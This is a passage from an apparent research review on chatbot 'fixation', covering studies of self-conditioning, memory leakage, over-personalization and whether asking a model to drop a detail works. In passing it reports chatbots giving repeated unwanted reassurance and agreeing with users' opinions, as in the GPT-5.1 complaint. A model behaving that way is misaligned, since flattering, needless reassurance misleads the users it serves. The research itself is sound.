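Lin and colleagues also trained a model to rely less on its early guesses. They used two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and read the whole problem in one message. The other, the student, read the drawn-out conversation with its own replies and wrote a final answer. At every token of that answer, the method compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to each possible next token, and adjusted the student to reduce this quantity:

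Σ *p*(student) × log(*p*(student) ÷ *p*(teacher))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token to which the teacher assigns a low one, such as a number from one of the student's early guesses.

Accuracy on the drawn-out mathematics problems rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, and accuracy on whole problems stayed at 90.2%. The average score across six kinds of task, including coding and summarising, rose from 41.7 to 55.1, even though the training used only mathematics. When the researchers planted a wrong solution in the assistant's turn, the trained model was still right 89.3% of the time. Other models improved less in mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B gaining 7 points and Qwen3-4B less than 2.

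A model could get these results by ignoring all its earlier replies, but that would make it a poor chatbot. To test for this, Lin and colleagues had the model make up a number during the conversation and add it to the final answer. The number appeared only in the model's own reply, and accuracy was again 82.5%, so the trained model could still use its replies when the task required them.

Only companies that train models can use this remedy, and it might not reduce fixation. Lin and colleagues note that real conversations contain irrelevant side information, which their tests left out. Such information differs from an early guess, which competes directly with the right answer. A remark about a design career, for example, is true but doesn't belong in the reply.

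### Traces inside the model

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for the internal change that an earlier answer leaves behind. The study used 22 models that anyone can download and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions, each pair about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's first turn and measured the effect on its second answer:

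effect = log-odds of "Yes" after an earlier "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after an earlier "No"

The two conversations differed by one token. In 21 of the models, that token changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points.

A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Armstrong subtracted the numbers after "No" from those after "Yes" and averaged the differences over many questions, which gave one direction, or pattern of change, for each model. Removing that pattern from a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random pattern left at least 75% in the instruction-trained models.

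An earlier reply can influence a later one without making the model repeat itself. In 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models in the experiment, an earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for most pairs. Some of these reversals are consistent, since a model that has called chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But consistency can't explain all of them. When Armstrong told one Qwen model to answer as a helpful assistant and not as a person taking a survey, the share of pairs in which an earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely rose from 12% to 81%.

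Removing the pattern also had side effects, making Gemma-2-27B's perplexity 15 times as high. Leaving alone the first token, where the attention sink sits, limited the increase in perplexity to 10% in that model and at most 1.3% in the other 18 instruction-trained models. Even then, Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% of its answers to questions asked on their own. In that model, the pattern seems to carry a general tendency to say yes or no as well as the memory of one answer.

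#### The "geometric trap"

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether behaviour persists from one reply to the next. They tracked false statements, agreement with the user's opinion, and refusals to answer. For each behaviour, they added two probabilities:

persistence = P(present, if present in the last reply) + P(absent, if absent in the last reply)

The sum would be 1 if the last reply made no difference. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and six sets of questions. Refusals persisted most. On one set, a model refused 89% of the time after a refusal, compared with 30% after any other reply. False statements persisted least, at about 1.12. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four sets the researchers could test.

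Simhi and colleagues explain this persistence geometrically. They averaged the model's internal state over replies with a behaviour and over replies without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was largest for refusals (34° to 67°) and mostly smallest for false statements (6° to 14°). Behaviours with larger angles also tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.78. When a behaviour started or stopped, the internal state turned only about 77% of the way towards its new position, on average, so it seemed to keep some trace of the previous reply. Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, because a larger angle may make it harder for the model's behaviour to change.

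The word "trap" overstates the evidence. A correlation doesn't show that the angle causes the persistence, whereas Armstrong changed the internal states and saw the answers change. Some of the persistence also has a simpler explanation. The researchers ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before, and a model is likely to refuse two similar dangerous requests whatever it has just said. When they compared one Llama model's replies to the same question after different earlier behaviour, the persistence figures were only 1.03 to 1.20.

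When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, most of the persistence disappeared. This is a problem for the loop as an explanation of fixation, because users complain about details that reappear in replies to unrelated requests. However, a repeated detail might make the conversation less varied than it looks. If every reply mentions graphic design, graphic design remains a topic whatever the user asks about.

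The same study found that the latest reply had the most influence and that the effect dropped sharply for replies two or three turns back. On its own, that would make an early remark's influence fade. But if the model keeps repeating the remark, each repetition puts it back in the newest reply. This could explain why some early remarks seem to keep their influence, even if models give no extra weight to the start of a conversation.

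### What the loop cannot explain alone

The loop doesn't explain why the model first mentions the detail, because the model can't copy the detail from its own replies until one of them contains it. That first mention might happen because words already in the context are more likely to come up again, or because the model wrongly judges the detail to be relevant.

Building on earlier replies also does not always strengthen what they contain. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns and recorded their stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 3 percentage points, while that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The study is too small to settle much, with only 15 questions per model, and it measured confidence rather than repetition. Still, it found no sign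 of a general tendency for models to become more confident in a point each time they return to it.

Earlier replies are often useful, too. About a third of the later messages in Huang and colleagues' conversations referred to something earlier without giving concrete feedback. One user, for example, wrote that "the second one is not working" about a list of references. A model that couldn't see its own list couldn't identify the reference. Replies can also preserve asides that matter later, such as an allergy.

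The GPT-5.1 complaint only partly fits the loop explanation. The repetition lasted for hours, as we would expect from a loop. But ChatGPT stopped when the user told it to, even though its earlier reassurances were presumably still in the transcript. If those reassurances were driving the repetition, a single instruction was enough to outweigh them.

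## The view that models misjudge which details matter

If a user mentions a cat in passing, it has no bearing on a later question about graphic design, but it matters if they ask which flowers to buy, because lilies are poisonous to cats. A chatbot can bring up the cat where it doesn't help, which is fixation, or it can forget the cat and recommend lilies. On this view, these opposite mistakes both come from poor judgement of what matters to the request.

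How a chatbot should use a detail depends on the request as well as the detail. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. If the user asks about a new treatment guideline, the chatbot can use technical language and skip the basics. If the user asks which treatment suits a particular patient, the user's profession may still affect the wording but shouldn't affect the choice of treatment.

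A simple calculation shows why general caution can't prevent both mistakes. Suppose a chatbot estimates the probability *p* that a detail matters to a request. It should use the detail if:

*p* × (cost of missing it) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of using it needlessly)

If failing to mention a shellfish allergy when it matters is 100 times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the chatbot should mention it even when *p* is 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to be above 50%. Making a chatbot more reluctant to use details raises the threshold for all of them, including allergies. To reduce both mistakes, the chatbot needs better estimates of *p* or a better sense of how bad each mistake is.

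### Asides that models overlook

For *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote 34 long conversations in Chinese to test whether models remember and apply something the user mentioned casually. In one of them, the user says in their second message that "cat hair is all over my couch and clothes lately." About forty messages on skincare, television and yoga follow. The user then asks for ten long-flowering plants for the living room and bedroom, and suggests lilies and roses.

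Each reply gets a score out of 100, based on the weighted requirements it meets. In the cat conversation, these include warning the user about the danger and suggesting safe alternatives. A reply that recommends any flower toxic to cats, such as tulips or hyacinths, scores zero.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average on these conversations, at 71.2, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.1, Grok 4.5 scored 48.9, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last of the 22 model set-ups with 19.2. Ye and colleagues designed the test after seeing similar failures in real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot. But they chose the 34 conversations from 64 candidates partly because models did poorly on them, so the scores don't measure how often chatbots overlook asides in ordinary use.

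Forgetting is only one reason for a low score. In a pet-safety conversation, Grok 4.5 remembered the cat and recognized lilies as toxic, but it recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats. Letting models reason before replying raised the average score by 13 to 21 points in the five model families that Ye and colleagues tested both ways. The remark was in the context either way, so the models without reasoning often failed to find it or to work out what it implied.

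The test scores only the final reply. A model that had mentioned the cat in every earlier reply would lose no points, even if the user found this annoying. A high score therefore shows that a model can use an aside when it matters, but not that it can ignore it the rest of the time.

### When earlier replies help

Removing a model's earlier replies had mixed results in the real chats described in the previous section. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on 17 model set-ups, keeping the user's messages but changing the model's replies. The table shows average scores for casual asides and for facts that the user revised several times, such as a price that rose and fell before returning to its original level.

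| Earlier replies in the conversation | Casual asides | Revised facts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 44.3 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.5's | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| None | 41.2 | 75.1 |

Removing GPT-5.5's replies lowered the scores of 12 of the 17 set-ups for casual asides, including DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which fell from 45.1 to 16.6. The other five did about as well or better.

Removing a model's own replies had a less consistent effect. Eight set-ups scored higher without them and nine scored lower. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 48.5 to 69.6. These figures come from one run per set-up, so small differences may be due to chance.

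Ye and colleagues think GPT-5.5's replies helped because they turned the aside into an explicit constraint. After a remark about cat hair, for example, a good reply might say that any plants in the home should be safe for pets, a rule the model can then find more easily when the user asks about flowers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly because it removed whole replies, not just the sentences that restated the aside.

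If the explanation is right, the same habit could cause fixation. A model whose replies usefully turn "I have a cat" into a rule about plants might also turn "I plan to become a graphic designer" into an unhelpful theme for the whole conversation. Keeping replies has another drawback. When facts were revised, models did much better without their own replies, probably because those replies contained outdated values.

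### Memories that leak into unrelated answers

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite mistake in *PersistBench*. They gave 18 models short lists of facts about a user, like those a chatbot with memory might store, and then asked a question. They define cross-domain leakage as an irrelevant memory from another area of the user's life inappropriately influencing the reply.

The test has 200 questions designed to provoke leakage and 100 that the model can answer well only by using the memories. The second group is meant to catch models that avoid leakage by ignoring memories altogether. Each list has 4 to 16 memories, with an average of 10. Another model rated how badly irrelevant memories had affected each reply on a scale from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as a failure.

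The median model failed on 53% of the leakage questions, but the test made failure more likely in two ways. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also let each model answer each question three times and counted a failure if any reply leaked. A model with an independent 22% chance of leaking in each reply would fail about 53% of the questions.

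The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Failed through leakage | Failed to use all the relevant memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |

Some models seem better than others at judging which memories to use. GPT-4o rarely leaked memories but often missed useful ones, while Grok 4 did the reverse. All 18 models would follow that pattern if they had the same judgement and differed only in how readily they used memories. But Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both measures, Llama 4 Maverick did badly on both, and the two failure rates had only a weak negative correlation across all the models (−0.38).

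#### What makes a memory leak

Pulipaka and colleagues swapped the memories at random between questions to check whether the memories themselves caused the leakage. Failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. Most failures therefore depended on how a particular memory related to a particular question, not just on the presence of irrelevant facts.

In many of the failures, the question was loosely connected to a memory. Some questions used a broad idea that could link unrelated subjects, and others repeated a phrase from a memory. A loose connection could also explain why Gemini linked a user's cat with graphic design. Failures after a repeated phrase fit both the view that models misjudge relevance and contextual entrainment, and the swapping test can't distinguish between these explanations.

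Reasoning before the reply didn't reliably prevent leakage. In the Kimi K2 family, the reasoning model leaked on 49.5% of the questions and the ordinary one on 61.5%. In the Qwen3-235B family, the reasoning model leaked more, at 91% compared with 76%. But both reasoning models were better at using relevant memories. Reasoning may help a model find uses for a detail without always helping it reject poor uses.

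### Returning to the same preference

*PersistBench* tests one question at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps returning to the same fact. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PersonaMem-v3*. They created histories for 200 simulated users from anonymised records of social media activity, and used GPT-5.5 to add details such as chats and calendar entries. The models then answered requests using the full history, a shorter memory or a search of the user's files.

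Five of the tasks measure over-personalization, which means using true information about someone where it is unneeded, unwelcome or harmful to the answer. One uses general questions to test whether the model brings in irrelevant preferences. Two others test whether it keeps private matters private and follows requests not to use certain information. The remaining two test for repetition, one in social media recommendations and the other in chatbot replies.

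In the chatbot task, the user asks varied questions that each give the model a chance to mention the same preference. The model may use the preference a few times, but should then stop steering every answer back to it. The eight set-ups scored 80.5% to 98.2%, where a higher score means less over-personalization. They scored 74.9% to 87.3% on the general questions and 59.8% to 84.7% on repeated recommendations.

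These results are more encouraging than the leakage rates in *PersistBench*, although the tests measure different things. Models from 2026 can usually stop repeating a preference in this task, even when the questions invite it. Repetition seems harder to avoid when the model has to recommend things the user will like.

Models also had trouble telling when an interest had ended. In a separate task, the user no longer needed help with something temporary, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated preference in about 26% of cases when it used a written summary of the user, and in about 51% when it used Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves stored facts. A chatbot could make the same mistake with a passing remark if it takes a momentary frustration or a figure of speech for a lasting concern.

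Jiang and colleagues also found that a written summary could reduce or worsen over-personalization, depending on the model. Across three of the tasks, GPT-5.5's average fell from about 75% with the full history to 71% with a summary, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from below 60% to about 70%. They suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in a tidy profile as safe to use, and that Gemini is more easily influenced by sensitive events in the raw history. When they added 40 posts about sensitive events to the summaries, Gemini's score fell by 5.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.5, while 40 ordinary posts made almost no difference. This supports the suggestion about Gemini, but it doesn't show how either model selects what to use.

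### Why reducing one mistake can increase the other

The simplest way to reduce needless personal details is to tell the model to use fewer of them. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried several standing instructions from *PersistBench* on seven models. The table gives the average failure rates.

| Instruction about memories | Failed through leakage | Failed to use all the relevant memories |
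|---|---|---|
| Use them actively to personalise replies | 74% | 19% |
| Standard instruction, similar to those in commercial chatbots | 56% | 23% |
| Detailed guidance on when to use them | 43% | 22% |
| Ignore them unless clearly necessary | 28% | 32% |

Telling models to ignore memories halved leakage but made them miss more of the useful ones. In an extreme case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage rate fell from 64% to 4%, but the share of questions on which it missed at least one relevant memory rose from 0% to 47%. The model had become much less likely to use any memory, relevant or not.

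Detailed guidance worked better, cutting Gemini's leakage to 34% without causing it to miss any useful memories. This suggests that some leakage does come from misjudged relevance, and that a clear explanation can improve the judgement. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the guidance after seeing the test's marking criteria, so the guidance may work less well elsewhere.

Developers can also filter memories before the model sees them. A common method represents the meaning of each memory and of the user's question as a list of numbers, then keeps only the memories whose numbers are similar enough to the question's. When Pulipaka and colleagues made this filter very strict, average leakage fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20% to 97%.

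Similarity is a poor guide to relevance because a useful detail may be about something different from the request. For example, "Cat hair is all over my couch" has little in common with a question about flowers, and seeing the connection depends on knowing that some flowers poison cats. Asking another model to choose the memories gave a less extreme result, with leakage falling from 50% to 31% and failures to use relevant memories rising from 19% to 27%.

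### Attempts to reduce both mistakes

Hannoon and colleagues tried keeping all the memories but grouping them under headings such as health, work and education, instead of giving the model one long list. In the most successful version, a model sorted the memories into 11 standard groups and could add new groups when needed.

Grouping memories under headings reduced leakage in all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Failures to use relevant memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. The headings may help a model separate facts about one part of life, such as school, from questions about another, such as health. But the average model still failed on nearly half the leakage questions. Grouping also worked less well when a memory fitted several headings, such as a fact about a pet that affects someone's home, budget and choice of plants.

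In *MemAdapter*, Ning and colleagues' method, the model first generates hypothetical tasks in which a memory might come up and identifies what the memory could properly influence in each. It then compares those possibilities with the actual request and writes an instruction for how to use the memory. Finally, it writes the answer and checks that each use of a memory stays within those limits.

Ning and colleagues designed this method mainly to reduce sycophancy, but they also measured leakage with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems. Leakage fell by 3 to 10.5 points in four systems and rose by half a point in the fifth. Failures to use relevant memories fell in two systems and rose in three, with the largest rise from 3% to 9%.

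Self-ReCheck, a simpler method that filters out unnecessary memories, reduced leakage more than MemAdapter did in four of the five systems. It missed more useful memories than MemAdapter in two of those four systems and slightly fewer in the other two.

Grouping memories by subject raised leakage by 1 to 2.5 points in every system in these tests, whereas Hannoon and colleagues found that it reduced leakage in every model. The difference may be due to the model, or to the memory systems, which had selected the memories before they were grouped. Neither team tested these explanations. For now, grouping looks like an easy change that can help in some products, but not a dependable fix.

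### Whether training encourages personal details

Companies train chatbots partly by rewarding replies that people or other models prefer. If the preferred replies tend to sound personal or caring, a model could learn to mention the user's circumstances too often. It could also learn to treat a casual remark as a sign of distress, which would fit the repeated reassurance in the GPT-5.1 complaint. OpenAI has linked one unwanted verbal habit, the goblin metaphors, to training incentives.

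Experiments with standing instructions provide some indirect support for the idea that rewarding caring replies during training causes fixation. When Hannoon and colleagues told models to personalise actively, average leakage rose from 56% to 74%, so pressure to be personal can increase the use of irrelevant details. But they gave the instruction to models that were already trained, so the result doesn't show that the training reward has the same effect. A proper test would train two copies of a model that differ only in that reward, then compare how often each brings up irrelevant details.

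Pulipaka and colleagues suggest training models in the other direction, by penalising inappropriate use of memories, but they did not test this. The trade-off would probably apply here too. A model penalised only for needless mentions could learn to ignore important details such as allergies, so the training would also need to penalise missing those details.

Developers' written guidelines have the same problem. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, told their chatbot to personalise its replies but to judge which details were relevant. The results for standing instructions suggest that this kind of conditional rule is better than telling a chatbot always to use personal details or to ignore them by default, but they don't show how well Akbulut and colleagues' wording works.

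### How far the results apply to a single chat

The evidence that models miss details comes from remarks within a conversation, so it applies fairly directly to a passing comment, at least in Chinese. Most of the evidence that they overuse details involves stored information instead. *PersistBench* puts memories in the product's instructions to the model, and *PersonaMem-v3* draws on histories from several apps.

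That difference could make overuse more common in the tests than in an ordinary chat. A stored memory reaches the model as a fact worth keeping, often with directions to use it. A remark in a chat comes with the surrounding messages, which may show that it was a joke or that the subject has changed. But the model's replies can repeat a remark many times during a chat, and most of the memory tests don't include this repetition.

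Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations. The failure rates stayed close to the original ones, even when the earlier messages were about something else, so leakage can persist through a longer chat and a change of subject. But the personal facts were still in stored memory, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would overuse something the user said in the chat itself.

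Researchers could use the cat conversation in *Hy-MultiTurn* to test whether a model can remember the cat when it matters and leave it out otherwise. They could keep the remark about cat hair but replace the final request for flowers with one unrelated to the cat, such as a birthday message for a colleague. They could then count how often the reply mentions cats, with and without the remark, and run the original flower request for comparison.

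## Whether telling the model to drop a detail works

The easiest remedy for fixation is to send a message such as "stop mentioning my design career," which leaves the rest of the conversation intact. But the earlier mentions stay in the transcript, and the message adds another. If the user has mentioned a design career once and the chatbot has brought it up in ten replies, the request is the twelfth mention, and a reply such as "Understood, I'll stop bringing up your design career" is the thirteenth.

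Asking the model to drop a detail therefore makes the detail more likely to come up again by naming it, through contextual entrainment, but also less likely because the model is trained to follow instructions. Suppose the extra mention raises the logit of "design" by 1 and the instruction lowers it by 4. The odds of the word fall to about a twentieth. If the mention instead raised the logit by 4 and the instruction lowered it by 1, the odds would grow about twentyfold.

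Users report both success and failure. The GPT-5.1 user's request ended six hours of reassurance, while a Claude user's requests failed.

### Asking a model to forget old values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 items and then asked for the latest value of each. The item "visual art", for example, might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat. Each item had between 3 and 400 updates, mixed with updates to the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates grew, and the wrong answers were often outdated values.

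Late in the stream, the researchers inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to one item. With 100 updates per item, this improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Errors also clustered around the instruction. Models tended to return values from just before it, even though the right answer came later. Items without a forget instruction showed no such cluster. The instruction seems to have made the models more likely to answer from the text they were told to forget.

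In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined why models return old values after an update. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from a model's internal state. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The update was present in the model's internal state, but the answer didn't reflect it. A request to drop a detail might fail in the same way, registering in the model's internal state without changing what it writes.

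These experiments are the strongest evidence that simply asking doesn't work, but the task is very different from an ordinary request. The model has to pick one value out of many similar ones, whereas a user who wants to hear less about graphic design isn't asking it to retrieve anything. Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, and newer models do better on simple versions of the task. When Guo and colleagues gave one item 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini were right on all 36. Newer models still struggle with harder versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about logs of 2,048 operations that depended on one another.

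Models can also struggle to disregard details in conversations. Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, used 2,000 dialogues to test whether models can disregard some information while still using the rest. Models did well when there was nothing to disregard but much worse when there was, and those with better memory weren't necessarily better at forgetting. According to *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), even the strongest models tested leaked a substantial share of the information they should have suppressed. It also points out that a chat message can't reach information held in a separate memory, so a chatbot might drop a detail for the rest of one conversation and mention it again in the next.

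### Forbidding a word

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models for a similar effect, which they call ironic rebound. Each of their 5,000 prompts gave a topic and forbade a word, as in a request to write about a trip to Paris without mentioning "Eiffel". Up to 1,024 tokens of filler followed, and the researchers then measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next:

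rebound = log₂ P(word after this filler) − average log₂ P(word after the longest fillers)

A rebound of 1 means the word is twice as likely as after the longest fillers, where the instruction should have the least influence.

The rebound appeared immediately after the instruction. It was strongest when the filler was about the same topic, weaker when the filler was grammatical but had little meaning, and weakest when the filler repeated the surrounding text. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or even negative rebound.

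Mann and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time. Heads in the first eight layers tended to suppress the forbidden word, and the heads that promoted it most were mainly in layers 12 to 17. Of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

The study shows that a forbidden word can become more likely, but not that forbidding it is the cause. The comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, so they never named the word, and naming it could be enough to produce the same pattern through contextual entrainment. A prompt that named the Eiffel Tower without forbidding it would separate the two explanations. A passage about Paris also makes "Eiffel" more likely, whether or not the prompt forbids the word.

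The result may also exaggerate the risk for someone dealing with fixation. The instruction in these prompts introduced the word, but a fixated conversation already contains it many times, so one more mention probably adds less than the first did. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions, including bans on a word.

### Announcing that a preference has changed

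Telling the model works best when the user's preferences have changed and the user says so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. The users mentioned life events that had changed their preferences, but didn't state the new preferences. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong options. The best model was right 52.8% of the time.

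Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations instead of the full history, though they still had to infer the change from the shortened history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a blog post written by an AI system, summarises a study that found an even larger gap. Across nine models and 27,720 test items, models followed explicit changes of preference almost perfectly but followed implied changes only 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. Some models worked out in their reasoning what an event meant for the user, then ignored that conclusion when answering. Presenting the task as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation improved accuracy by 52 points, but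 models then started overriding preferences that users had stated outright. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with HorizonBench's results.

This suggests that hinting is a poor way to get a chatbot to drop a detail, and that an explicit request is more likely to work. A user who changes the subject, or doesn't respond when the chatbot mentions graphic design, is relying on the model to infer that the detail no longer matters.

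However, a changed preference also gives the model something to use in place of the old one. For example, a vegetarian who now eats fish gives the model a new rule for choosing recipes. A user who still plans to become a graphic designer but is tired of hearing about it has no new fact to offer. If that user claimed to have given up the plan, the model might stop mentioning it, but any later advice on which course to take would be worse.

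### Dropping an idea but still mentioning it

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies set different tasks. Retrieving the latest of 400 values is hard because the model can mistake any of the older values for it. Banning a word can raise its probability even if the word never appears in a reply. Replacing a preference is easier because the user states the new one. Asking a chatbot to stop mentioning a career plan is most like banning a word, except that the chatbot has to avoid a whole theme throughout a long reply.

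Chu (2026) tested something closer to this in *AFVE-Bench*, a set of 192 short conversations in English and Chinese. In two-thirds of them, the user asked for a piece of writing based on one approach, then told the model to drop it for another. In one example, a guide for software developers has to switch from keeping users logged in to checking every request separately. The user wanted a document that stood on its own, without comparing the approaches or explaining what had changed.

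After such a change, eleven models produced 2,388 replies that fully adopted the new approach. About 20% of these replies still revealed the old approach, and nine in ten of those did so by contrasting it with the new one, using phrases such as "Unlike the earlier persistent-login approach". The share of replies that revealed the old approach was 5% for Llama 4 Maverick, 12% for GPT-5, 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

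If a user asks a chatbot with this habit to drop a career plan, it might begin its answer with "Leaving your design plans aside". The plan would no longer shape the advice, but the user would still have to read about it. This may be a common way for such requests to partly fail. However, Chu's users told the model to abandon an approach, not to avoid mentioning it, and an approach the user has asked for is more prominent in a conversation than a passing remark.

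A successful change usually lasted into the next reply. In the 982 cases where the first reply after the change did not reveal the old approach, only 3% of the next replies revealed it. In the 413 cases where the first reply did reveal it, 66% of the next replies did too. We would expect this pattern if mentioning a detail in one reply makes the model more likely to mention it in the next. The pattern could also arise if some of the writing tasks led the model to contrast the new approach with the old one every time.

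### Naming the old detail or only the new one

A user can avoid naming the detail by saying only what they want, for instance "answer just the question I ask." How much this helps depends on how much harm another mention does, which Guo and colleagues measured fairly directly. In 600 conversations, a user changed a preference about meals, music or ways of learning, then mentioned an old choice again shortly before asking for the current one. The researchers varied the wording of that last mention, and in one version replaced the old choice with neutral text.

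| Last mention before the question | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: gave an old choice | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: gave an old choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is "still thinking about" the old choice | 79.7% | 19.0% | 12.3% | 84.8% |
| The old choice "is no longer current" | 98.5% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 25.5% |
| Neutral text that doesn't name the old choice | 95.0% | 2.8% | 62.3% | 17.0% |

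GPT-4o did best when the user named the old choice and cancelled it. Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, was correct about as often with the cancellation as with the neutral text, but it gave an old choice more often when the user had just named one, so the cancellation acted partly as a reminder.

The position of the mention mattered in the same way. In a separate comparison, Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7% when the cancelled choice appeared 2 to 8 messages before the question instead of 20 to 32. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position.

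Guo and colleagues also put the guidance in the question, asking for the most recent explicit update and adding that later mentions of earlier choices didn't count. With the ambiguous "still thinking about" sentence left in place, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.7% but lowered Qwen's from 12.3% to 7.3%.

Stating the right answer can help a great deal. In another of their experiments, reminding Gemma-2-9B of the current preference just before the question raised its accuracy from 47% to 83%. But someone who only wants a subject dropped has no such answer to give.

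Other comparisons show no clear advantage for positive wording. Wang and Sun found that telling models to pay close attention to the updates that followed helped about as little as telling them to forget the earlier ones. In a third of Chu's conversations, the user requested the new approach without ever having asked for the old one. Models still revealed the old approach in 19.3% of the replies that adopted the new one, compared with 20.5% when the user had asked for the old approach once and 19.0% when they had asked twice. This isn't a clean test of wording, because the opening message of every conversation listed the old approach as an option, and the earlier requests differed too.

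None of these studies compares "stop mentioning my career plans" with "answer just the question I ask" in a conversation where the chatbot is already fixated. The GPT-4o results suggest that users of capable chatbots needn't worry much about naming the detail. Naming it also lets them say when the chatbot should use it, as in "only bring up my design plans if I ask about courses or jobs." Hannoon and colleagues' results for stored memories suggest that such an instruction is less likely to suppress useful details than a general one to ignore them.

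### A short exchange before the next request

Another approach is to change what the model has read most recently. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a chatbot's manner changes during long coding sessions. After hours of coding, a model may name Python as its favourite programming language, even though it says in a new chat that it has no preferences. The researchers scored replies from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant manner. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after a real coding session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

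To reverse the change in the models' manner, the researchers inserted a short exchange just before the next question. One user message reminded the model of its role and another demonstrated the kind of answer they wanted, each followed by a scripted reply from the assistant. Nearly all the models they measured returned to their usual manner, even though the whole session was still in the context, and the effect didn't noticeably fade over the period they tested. Control exchanges suggested that the inserted exchange worked as a general reset, so the particular reminder may not have mattered much.

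Wang and Sun had a similar result with their streams of updates. Announcing that a new session was beginning did little. A staged exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave made-up answers, and the user then introduced a new batch of updates worked much better. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates per item as it normally was at 30 to 45.

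One possible reason is that the newest reply influences the next one most, as Simhi and colleagues found. After a new exchange, the newest reply is a different example. If so, a fixated chatbot might stop bringing up a detail after a single reply that leaves it out, but neither study tested details mentioned in passing.

A general reset can also weaken details the user wants to keep. Wang and Sun warn that theirs reduces the influence of everything before it, which could include a user's shellfish allergy. Both teams also wrote the assistant's side of the exchange themselves, which most chat apps don't allow. In those apps the model writes its own reply, and one like "I won't mention your design career again" repeats the detail in the newest message. It may therefore help to put the request in the same message as the next question and ask the chatbot not to acknowledge the request.

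## What removing a detail from the transcript can and cannot fix

Editing the transcript can remove earlier mentions of a detail, whereas telling the model to drop the detail leaves them in place. If no trace of the detail remains in the context, it can't affect the next reply. The model then receives the same text as if the user had never mentioned the detail, so each possible reply has the same probability as it would have had without the mention.

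Removing the remark from the transcript removes its influence, but the model might still mention graphic design by chance, or write "you're not crazy" because it tends to use that phrase anyway. A detail may also remain in stored memories or thinking blocks after the user has edited the visible messages.

The main difficulty is finding every trace of the detail. For example, a search can find replies that mention a career plan, but it can't find replies that reflect the plan without mentioning it.

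### An eight-message example

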